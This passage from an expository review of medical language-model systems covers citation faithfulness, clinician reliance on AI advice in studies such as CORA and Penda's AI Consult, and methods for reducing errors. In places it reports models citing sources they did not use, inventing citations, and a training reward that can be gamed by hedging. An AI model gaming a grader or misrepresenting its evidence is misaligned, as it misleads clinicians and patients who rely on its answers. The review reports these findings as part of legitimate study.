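Caruzzo and colleagues propose an entity check, which verifies that the cited evidence concerns the drug in the question. Measured against human labels, it detected mismatches with 97.0% precision and 98.7% recall. At the error rate in deployment, 740 answers would contain about 58 mismatches, and the check would miss about one of them.

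The number of false alarms is harder to predict because precision depends on how common the error is. If a check has this precision and recall on a test set in which half the answers contain the error, it wrongly flags about 3% of the answers without the error. If only 7.8% of answers contained the error, the same check would have a precision of about 73%. A hospital would therefore need to measure precision on its own questions before relying on such a check.

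### Correct diagnoses without the supporting findings

A model's explanation can also fail to support its conclusion. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 468 cases in two forms. In one, the model received the whole case. In the other, it received only the patient's basic details and main complaint, and had up to ten turns to request the history, examination and test results from a simulated patient, one request per turn. It then gave a diagnosis and three supporting findings. The findings earned full marks only if all three came from the conversation and clearly supported the diagnosis.

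When the models had to gather the evidence themselves, diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 12.75 percentage points, and the share of cases with full marks for evidence fell by 24.36 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 49.4% of cases correctly but received full marks for evidence in only 42.5%. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model reached a correct diagnosis without adequate evidence in about 7% of cases.

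That 7% is a minimum, because it is the difference between two averages. If any cases with good evidence had the wrong diagnosis, there must be an equal number of cases, in addition to the 7%, with a correct diagnosis and inadequate evidence.

The models may have reached some of these diagnoses by choosing the most common cause of the patient's complaint. They may also have recognized the cases, since almost half came from two public sets of medical exam questions. Either method could fail for a patient with an unusual illness. In other cases, the model may have collected good evidence but listed the wrong three findings.

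The grading is also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers and was one of the models tested. DeepSeek-V3's evidence score is 54.3% in the paper's text, the highest of any model, but 50.2% in the results table, below two Qwen models. The simulated patient could also deny a symptom that the record did not mention, which may have misled some models.

### Planting words to test a citation

Even when a source supports the answer, none of this shows whether the model used it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant material to the context should not change which document the system cites.

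They tested this by planting short phrases from a model's answer in documents that should not be cited for it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with general-knowledge questions:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four words from a sentence and add them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
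3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage.

When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article about Heath Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

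A planting test needs a control, because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each result with a run that had no planted words:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

On one set of questions, the results were:

| Where the researchers planted the words | Cited with the words | Cited without the words | Difference |
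|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the answer had not cited | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 points |
| A passage from an unrelated question | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 points |
| A passage already cited for another sentence | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |

The last row counts a citation anywhere in the answer. The 84.1% figure reflects the researchers' selection of passages that the model was already citing, but without the control it would look like strong evidence of unfaithful citation. Wallat and colleagues reported rates of 12% to 57% for a larger model, Command R+, without such a control.

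On the other three sets of questions, the effect for uncited passages was 9.1, 14.8 and 2.9 points. Three versions of the model trained with rewards for correct answers did no better, which makes sense because citing the wrong passage did not reduce the reward. In medicine, *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for the outcome used wording less similar to its best supporting evidence than a model also rewarded for support. However, similar wording does not prove that either model used the evidence.

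A citation that moves can still be faithful, because after planting, the altered passage contains some of the answer's words, and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check the cases by hand.

A citation that stays in place can also be unfaithful. In the metformin example, a model could answer from memory, look for a passage that agrees, and cite the label every time. Planting irrelevant words tests whether they can attract a citation, but it cannot detect this reliance on memory. To detect it, researchers have to change the evidence itself, as Zhou and colleagues did when they altered a statement in a passage.

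van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question with a supporting document and with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of the model's internal processing between the two runs. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. Strengthening the components involved restored over 90% of missing citations while barely affecting the answers. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes, at least for simple questions in one small model.

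Another method infers the source of a statement from the model's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of its input, instead of asking the model to cite. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), the model's text was more often faithful to the clinical record when this method identified its sources correctly. But heavy attention to a passage does not prove that the passage changed the answer.

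### Removing findings to test an explanation

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested explanations by removing evidence. Six models answered 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and listed the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. A concept counted as causal if the answer changed:

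causal faithfulness = number of concepts whose removal changed the answer / number of concepts listed

In one case, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a feature of DiGeorge syndrome. Removing the heart defect from the case changed its answer, but removing the facial features did not. The model scored 0.60 because three of its five concepts counted as causal.

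Across all questions, only 23.3% of the listed concepts were causal. Correct answers scored 0.212 on average, compared with 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterward.

The simplest alternative explanation is that easy questions contain more clues than a model needs. If a patient has intense thirst, high blood glucose and a high HbA1c (a measure of average glucose over recent months), a doctor would still diagnose diabetes from any two of these facts. Her explanation would therefore score zero on this test even if she had used all three. The test measures whether each concept is necessary, not whether the model used it.

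Models can also fill gaps with what they learned in training. *MAM-AI* (2026), a report on a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, found that retrieved passages lowered answer scores more for larger models, and attributed this to those models' existing knowledge. In a multiple-choice exam, the answer options provide further clues.

Incorrect answers may score higher because the model was unsure. An uncertain answer can change after a small edit, but it can also change when the same question is asked again. When the researchers repeated unedited questions ten times for another part of the study, the models' average consistency was about 88%. If a model gives its usual answer 88% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time, two runs will differ in 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of cases. The average across questions could be lower, because answers to some questions are much less stable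 than answers to others. Still, if the deletion test used the same settings, chance could explain a large part of the 23.3%.

The results fit this explanation. Causal scores were higher when a model's answers were less consistent (r = −0.466), and MedGemma's causal score was 0.90 on the questions it answered least consistently. The study describes no control in which the model answered the unedited question again, which would be the equivalent of the run without planted words.

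In the newborn example, it is also unclear what the researchers deleted. Two of the three causal concepts were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, but the model inferred both, and the published summary of the case names neither among the patient's findings.

Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removing a term can leave other clues in place or make the case less coherent, so the score can be too low or too high. A fairer test would remove related findings together, or replace a finding with its opposite, such as a normal glucose result. It would also repeat the unedited question to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

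Adding a misleading cue avoids the problem of redundant clues. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) took cases in which a genetic alteration makes a disease resistant to a drug and added one sentence that falsely attributed a conclusion to the model. GPT-4.1's rate of strongly recommending the drug rose from 6.3% to 55.6%, while Claude Opus 5's rose only from 2.6% to 3.9%. The genetic evidence was the same, so GPT-4.1's recommendations must have depended partly on the added sentence.

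### What a citation can establish

If a doctor reads the cited passage and finds that it supports the answer for her patient, she has a good reason to accept the answer, however the model reached it. But she cannot tell from the citation whether the search missed a newer guideline or a note that the patient had stopped taking the drug. Zhang and colleagues point out in their guideline study that a fully supported claim can still be wrong if its source is out of date.

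Faithfulness matters more when nobody checks the answer or when the evidence changes. Gonehal, Wen and Novey note in *The Hallucination Dependence Index* that two models can both have 87% of their claims supported even if only one uses the evidence and the other predicts what it will contain. They propose giving a model the same prompt with different evidence and comparing the outputs.

A hospital could do the same with the metformin question by changing the eGFR in a test record from 38 to 58, or the cut-off in a copy of the label from 45 to 35. Either change should reverse the advice not to start the drug. If the model gives the same advice and citation with the same confidence, the hospital will know not to rely on the model when the real label changes.

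## Do clinicians catch the errors?

Developers usually leave the final decision to a clinician and expect her to catch the model's mistakes. A clinician and a model together can be safer than either alone. If a model is wrong on 12.5% of questions, a physician is wrong on 29.2%, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 3.7% of questions (0.125 × 0.292).

But physicians and the model may tend to make errors on the same hard questions, and a physician who disagrees with the model still has to work out which of them is right. Both problems occurred in the study that produced the two error rates above.

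### Physicians with and without CORA

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a RAG system for dermatology, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook, then answers with citations to the passages it used. For this study, it ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could host itself. The 46 participants came from 21 countries, and all but three had finished their specialist training.

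Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice exam questions from a pool of 320. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. The published counts also make it possible to separate the decisions in which CORA was right from those in which it was wrong:

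| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before | Physician right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Physicians who saw a wrong answer from CORA gave the right final answer only about a third of the time. In 44 of the 92 cases, they had been wrong from the start, and they never switched to the right answer. Only about 27 such cases would be expected if physicians' errors were unrelated to CORA's, so the questions that CORA got wrong were harder for physicians too. In the other 48 cases, physicians were right at first, but in 17 of them they changed to a wrong answer. CORA and the physician's final answer were both wrong in 61 of the 736 decisions (8.3%), more than twice the 3.7% expected from the simple argument.

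Physicians also rejected good advice. They switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 decisions where they were at first wrong and CORA was right. In 6 other decisions, they gave up a correct answer that CORA had agreed with, perhaps by mistake. CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians who used it.

That comparison favors CORA, because its model may have seen these public exam questions in training and the researchers used only questions for which the system had judged its search results sufficient. On case reports published after the model's training, CORA scored 62.2%. If physicians responded to right and wrong answers as they did in the study, then with CORA at 62.2% their accuracy would rise by about 3 points, compared with 12 in the study. This is a rough estimate, because the case-report questions were open-ended and no physicians answered them.

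### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The study's central finding concerns the decisions in which CORA and the physician initially disagreed and one of them was right:

| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician abandoned the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

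Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's answer were much more likely both to correct their own errors and to abandon a correct answer.

Trusting answers that seem well supported is generally sensible. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two physicians found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a reviewer who relies on apparent support will miss the few wrong answers that look well supported, which are the most important ones to catch.

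Chanda and colleagues conclude that displaying citations made wrong answers look well founded. That is plausible, but the study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing the answer, so those already persuaded by it may have judged the passages more generously. The 65% figure comes from only 23 decisions, although the gap between 15 of 23 and 2 of 25 is too large to attribute to chance.

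An outdated source can support a wrong answer, so the researchers' further claim that no source truly could is too strong. The old textbook passage on metformin, for example, supports outdated advice, and a doctor could read it carefully and still be misled.

### What happens in 100 decisions

Scaled to 100 decisions, the CORA results look like this:

| | Right with CORA | Wrong with CORA |
|---|---|---|
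| Right alone | 68 | 3 |
| Wrong alone | 15 | 14 |

The physicians were right 71 times alone and 83 times with CORA. They corrected 15 errors and introduced 3, so the net gain was 12:

change in correct decisions = errors corrected − errors introduced

Average accuracy reflects only the difference between the number of errors corrected and the number introduced. Suppose that another system led the same physicians to correct 27 errors and introduce 15. They would again be right 83 times, but five times as many patients would have been better off if the doctor had not consulted the system.

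Fifteen corrections outweigh three new errors if the errors are about equally serious, but they could matter less if they concern the choice of a skin cream and one of the new errors is a missed melanoma. Exam scores do not measure how serious each error is. CORA also may not have caused every change, because some physicians might have changed their answers simply because they had a second chance to think.

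### Following bad advice and leaving out good advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. It describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and less sharply, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among very experienced ones.

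In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI are also vulnerable. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources as they wished. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

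Physicians given error-free advice on all six cases averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on three of the six averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice as large, at 28 points for diagnostic reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis.

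The trial shows that errors in the advice made physicians less accurate, but not that they would have done better without any advice. Every physician had access to ChatGPT, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem without eliminating it. A system that is wrong in half of all cases is far worse than most doctors would tolerate, though such frequent errors might also have made the physicians more suspicious than usual.

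Other physicians leave out good advice from a model. The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomized study of 101 US physicians, who wrote management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. They did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but scored below many AI systems working alone. They also often left out valuable recommendations from the model. Wu and colleagues calculate that including those recommendations would have produced better plans than either the physicians or the model achieved. This estimate is an upper limit, because a physician would have to recognize the good recommendations without an answer key.

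*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three earlier trials that follow the same pattern. In each, physicians with a language model did not clearly outperform the model alone. One reason may be that doctors find it hard to judge how good a model is. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians rated models' analyses of nine cases. Their ratings rose with the models' scores on medical benchmarks, but by less and less as the scores got higher.

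### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The largest studies in routine care come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, non-physicians who can diagnose and prescribe on their own. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o, into its record software.

At first, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had clicked it. The advice contained something potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of these (58%) the final notes reflected the potentially harmful advice at least in part. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

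When the researchers checked the cases flagged as major safety concerns, most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. The treatment stayed in the notes because the clinician missed the error and the model did not flag it. This explains the cases better than a preference for harmful advice among clinicians would. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

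In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that automatically reviews each visit as the clinician fills in the record. It shows green for no concern, yellow for moderate concern and red for serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. The clinician decides first and the model checks her work, which reverses the usual arrangement.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this version. Penda gave access to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. After the first month, a trial run, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those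 without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

Some of this improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more and the raters saw only those notes. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (κ between 0.22 and 0.29). About 60% of patients did not respond to a follow-up call. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

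OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several authors worked at OpenAI, and others at Penda.

The benefit also depended on clinicians responding to the alerts. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then fixed delays in the software, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the figure fell to 20%. One infant with fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. The researchers could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts did not yet display reliably.

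A later trial, with less involvement from OpenAI, measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomized 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

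Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a smaller reduction.

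Reviewers again gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's role explains the earlier result. But the tool did not clearly improve how clinicians prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs or treated high blood pressure.

As part of the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 4% as at all unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Ignoring good advice was therefore a much more common problem than following bad advice, partly because few alerts gave bad advice.

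Two other studies in routine care provide less evidence on whether clinicians catch errors. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomized trial, specialists' notes looked much the same whether or not the specialists had received a chatbot's report on the patient. They evidently did not copy the reports, but they may have ignored them rather than checked them. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department pilot in which use of the system fell steadily over four weeks.

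### From test questions to patients

The CORA session was designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question, including reading the citations. The physicians were hurried, but they had no other work to do. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, and the clinician also had to examine the patient, prescribe and write the notes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, time pressure seemed to make automation bias more severe. It did not make the bias more frequent, but the experiment had too few cases to be confident about that.

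A clinician can examine the patient and learn things that the model does not know. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer who put a stethoscope to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She credited AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed.

Test results can serve the same purpose. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients, including the original scans and heart tracings. Specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assessments made with Google's AMIE system and 24.3% of those made without it. AMIE received only text reports. It wrongly reported abnormal muscle structure in one patient's heart, then corrected this when a cardiologist questioned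 it. It also treated one of two measurements of a patient's heart function as an error. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the tests.

The cardiologists reported hallucinations in eight cases, but their reports don't show how many they missed. Several of the researchers worked at Google. The study used past cases, so no patient's care depended on the answers.

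In the CORA study, software highlighted the relevant sentences, and the physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue. In a clinic, a doctor can accept an answer without opening the source, but she can also look up the full guideline and its date. The CORA physicians could not do this because the researchers had hidden the names of the sources and told them not to consult anything else. AI Consult gave a reason for each alert but was not designed to cite sources, so the Kenyan studies do not show whether citations mislead clinicians in practice.

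Checking the cited sources will not reveal a note that the search missed, such as the one recording that the patient had stopped taking metformin. The doctor could catch the resulting error by asking the patient what she takes, but nothing in the answer would prompt the doctor to ask.

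## What reduces the errors?

Clinicians catch only some of a system's errors, so developers also need to reduce the number it makes. Earlier sections described some remedies: filtering passages, grouping papers by trial, stating what status fields mean, and reciting the evidence before answering. The largest measured gains come from giving the model an explicit rule or having software apply the rule. Several other methods improve citations much more than answers.

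### Searching and reasoning in several steps

Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, describe a system called RaR. It answers a multiple-choice radiology question in five steps:

1. One model reduces the question to its key clinical concepts.
2. A supervisor module assigns each answer option to a separate research module.
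3. Each research module searches Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed reference site, and refines its query if necessary.
4. GPT-4o-mini writes up the evidence for and against each option, with citations.
5. The model under test reads this report and chooses an answer.

The researchers tested 25 models on 104 questions in mid-2025. Average accuracy was 67% from memory, 69% with ordinary single-search retrieval and 75% with RaR. On average, RaR turned a wrong answer into a right one on 14.3% of questions. The paper does not give the number that went the other way, but it follows from the published counts:

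right to wrong = right from memory + wrong to right − right with RaR = 1,746 + 375 − 1,942 = 179

That is 6.9% of the 2,600 answers, so RaR introduced roughly one error for every two it corrected. The balance varied by model. GPT-5 gained seven correct answers and lost none, while DeepSeek-R1 gained six and lost eight. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had simply asked the questions again.

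A radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant for only 48 of the 104 questions. On those 48, the models still chose a wrong answer about 20% of the time. The paper reports these errors as 9.2% because it divides by all 104 questions.

Wind and colleagues describe three types of remaining error. In shortcut errors, the model chose a familiar diagnosis without checking the evidence. In integration errors, it read each finding correctly but failed to combine them. In context independence errors, it answered correctly but disregarded the evidence, which is a failure of faithfulness that does not lower accuracy.

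It is unclear how much of the gain came from better reasoning. The radiologist improved from 51% to 68% after reading the same reports, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the evidence in them. RaR also organizes its search around the answer options, which a doctor's question does not have.

The average time per question rose from 54 to 324 seconds. Qwen3-235B needed 28 minutes per question instead of less than two, and got one more question right.

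### Asking for reasoning or citations

Changing the prompt takes much less work. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, Pawlik and Deniziak (2026) compared four prompts on six open-weight models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, using 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One prompt supplied no passages. The other three each supplied five textbook passages. Of these, one just asked for an answer, one required a citation for every claim, and one required structured reasoning, in which the model had to gather evidence, analyze the disease process, eliminate options and double-check.

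Structured reasoning lowered accuracy in all six models. Ordinary retrieval and strict citation generally raised accuracy compared with giving the models no passages, by as much as 41.2 points for Gemma 2 27B.

Formatting may explain part of both results. The scoring program looked for the word "Answer" followed by a letter, and a model that writes several hundred words of reasoning may not end that way. A 41-point gain is also more than one would expect from adding five textbook passages, so without them Gemma may often have left out the required answer line.

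Even with strict citation, the evaluation marked 87% to 88% of sentences from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as unsupported. But the measure only compares strings of characters in the answer with those in the passages, so it can reject a correct paraphrase and accept a sentence that reuses the passage's words to draw the wrong conclusion. It therefore cannot establish Pawlik and Deniziak's conclusion that strict citation is the strongest safeguard they tested. They also found that, when told to cite everything, some models invented citations or answered from memory.

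General instructions to reason carefully have also had mixed results elsewhere. Prompts that state a specific rule the model was failing to apply, such as what a status field means, have worked better.

### Rewarding supported claims

Developers can also train a model to support its claims. *MedAgent-R1* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that searches guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and PubMed, then lists its evidence with citations and gives an answer. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%. But the share of claims with no citation, or with a citation that did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

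In one example, this model correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. It added from memory that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The 38% reduction was in cardiovascular deaths, and major events fell by 14%.

The researchers then trained the model with a different reward:

reward = *A*·*G* + 0.2*V* + 0.5*F* − 0.1*S*

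*A* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. *V* is the share of searches that returned relevant material, and *S* is the number of searches divided by eight, capped at 1. To calculate *F*, a separate language model estimates the probability that each claim follows from a passage it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, *F* is the average score and the gate *G* is 1. If any claim scores 0.7 or lower, *F* is −0.5 and *G* is 0, so a correct answer earns no credit.

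With three searches, all of them relevant, the reward works out as follows:

| Answer | Claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All supported, average score 0.9 | 1.61 |
| Wrong | All supported, average score 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Right | At least one unsupported | −0.09 |

Training therefore favors a well-supported wrong answer over a right answer with one unsupported claim. The share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, but accuracy was 75.1%, barely higher than with the simpler reward.

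The new reward made the model rely more on its evidence. Replacing the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones lowered its accuracy by 16.6 points, compared with 5.2 points for the model rewarded only for correct answers. This larger drop is much better evidence of faithfulness than a well-placed citation. But relying more on the evidence also makes a failed search more harmful. With irrelevant passages, the model trained with the new reward scored 58.5%, while the other scored 69.4%.

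A model trained on another model's grades may learn to get high grades without supporting its claims. This could have happened here, because the grader missed about 16% of unsupported claims in a validation test. The researchers therefore used a different model, GPT-5.5, for the final evaluation, and two physicians checked 300 cited claims. The physicians found 5.2% of claims unsupported for the model trained with the new reward and 29.9% for the one trained with the simpler reward. Oddly, these rates almost match the overall ones, although the sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had marked as unsupported. The difference between the two trained models is still too large to dismiss.

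The model had not become vaguer either. It used 2.3 specific medical terms per sentence, compared with 2.1. But when the researchers doubled the weight on *F*, the model began to hedge, and its accuracy fell to 74.1% while its score for covering the important evidence rose. So a model-graded measure can be gamed if it has enough weight in training, and anyone who retrains such a model on other data would have to check for this again.

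Training took about 55 hours on eight data-center GPUs. Answers took 8.1 seconds each, compared with 4.5 for the untrained model with ordinary retrieval.

### Checking the finished answer

Another approach leaves the model as it is and checks what it wrote. MedRAGChecker, which Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) describe in *MedRAGChecker*, works in four steps:

1. A model splits the answer into short claims, such as "ibuprofen may cause gastrointestinal bleeding".
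2. Three small models judge whether the retrieved passages support each claim, contradict it or do neither.
3. Software looks up the claim's terms in a medical knowledge graph and scores how plausible the claim is.
4. If the passages seem to support the claim but the graph strongly conflicts with it, the system combines the two scores. Otherwise it keeps the verdict from the passages.

Aspirin can trigger Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver, in children with viral infections. In the researchers' example, an answer claimed that aspirin is safe for these children. The retrieved passages did not mention the syndrome, so the text check gave the claim a 0.93 probability of being supported. The graph gave it 0.05. The combined score was 0.18, and the system rejected the claim.

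Without the graph, the checker would have had the same blind spot as the model, because both relied on the same passages. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and a checker catches 80% of errors, only 2% of all answers are wrong and undetected. But if half of the model's errors come from a gap that the checker shares, and it misses all of those, the figure is 6%:

0.05 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.06

The graph also has gaps. Ji and colleagues tried one that covered 62.7% of the pairs of terms in the claims. For answers by the medical model Meditron3-8B, adding this graph raised the share of claims marked as contradicted from 14.6% to 27.3%. With a graph that covered 94.2% of the pairs, the share was 15.7%, or 13.5% with the rule in step 4. Every test used the same answers, so many of the extra contradictions marked with the first graph were probably false alarms.

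The small checkers also learned from GPT-4.1's labels, so they can repeat its mistakes. They agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of claims, but their F₁ score for contradictions, the most important category, was only 41.3 out of 100.

The comparison with human judgment is hard to interpret. On claims where adding the graph changed the verdict, the paper reports that human annotators agreed with the combined system 69.8% of the time and with the text check alone 63.4% of the time. The two methods give opposite verdicts on those claims, so the two rates should not add up to more than 100%, but they total 133.2%.

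Checking a claim takes about 0.3 seconds and costs about $0.0004. But this only flags claims, and the study did not measure whether removing or correcting the flagged ones improved the answers.

### Comparing each step with a guideline

A checker can also examine how a model reached its answer. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) introduces GLEAN, a checker for agents that request examinations and tests before making a diagnosis. The study used real hospital records of patients with one of three abdominal diseases (diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis).

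GLEAN retrieves guidelines for the agent's final diagnosis and uses a model to judge whether each step is consistent with them. It adds up the results, giving later steps more weight, and converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct. The researchers fitted this conversion on 100 labeled cases. If the result is uncertain, GLEAN retrieves another guideline and compares the steps with guidelines for competing diagnoses. The comparison matters because GLEAN would otherwise check a wrong diagnosis only against guidelines for the wrong disease.

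The same model made the diagnosis and judged the steps. Without guideline text, it scored a right diagnosis higher than a wrong one only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With one full guideline, this rose to 86%. A model can therefore catch some of its own errors when it has a guideline to check against.

Asking the model the same question many times adds no such outside information. One common method draws 16 answers and accepts the diagnosis that most of them share, but this fails when the model repeats a mistake. For pancreatitis, 47% of the smaller model's diagnoses were wrong even in the half with the most agreement, compared with 33% in the half that GLEAN rated highest.

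GLEAN can also reduce errors directly by selecting among several attempts at a diagnosis. Using it to select one of 16 attempts by Qwen3-30B raised accuracy from 58.9% to 78.3%, compared with 70.0% for choosing the most common answer. This is one of the larger gains from any checking method, but it requires 16 full attempts per patient and still leaves more than a fifth of the diagnoses wrong. Both models in the study were fairly small, and the study covered only three illnesses, while a hospital would also see patients with others.

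### Leaving calculations to software

Some tasks do not need a language model. Ordinary software can convert units, calculate a risk score, count the days between two dates or compare a dose with a limit, if the rule is explicit and the inputs are known. A program would not have made Claude's tenfold error in the child's antibiotic dose. It can also compare an eGFR of 38 with metformin's cut-offs of 30 and 45, but something else has to determine whether the patient already takes the drug.

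Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of this division of labor in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*. Their system finds the published rule for a medical calculator, and GPT-5.5 turns it into a short program. The system tests the program on eight examples and repairs it up to four times. A small model then extracts the values from each patient's note, and the program uses them to calculate the result.

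On 1,100 notes covering 55 calculators, the system gave the right final answer 86.7% of the time. The same small model with training but no program scored 69.5%, and the best result from prompting a model with one example was 62.7%.

Most of the remaining errors came from reading the notes or from the benchmark's output rules. The small model extracted 97.5% of values correctly, but a calculator needs about six values on average. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.975⁶, or about 86%.

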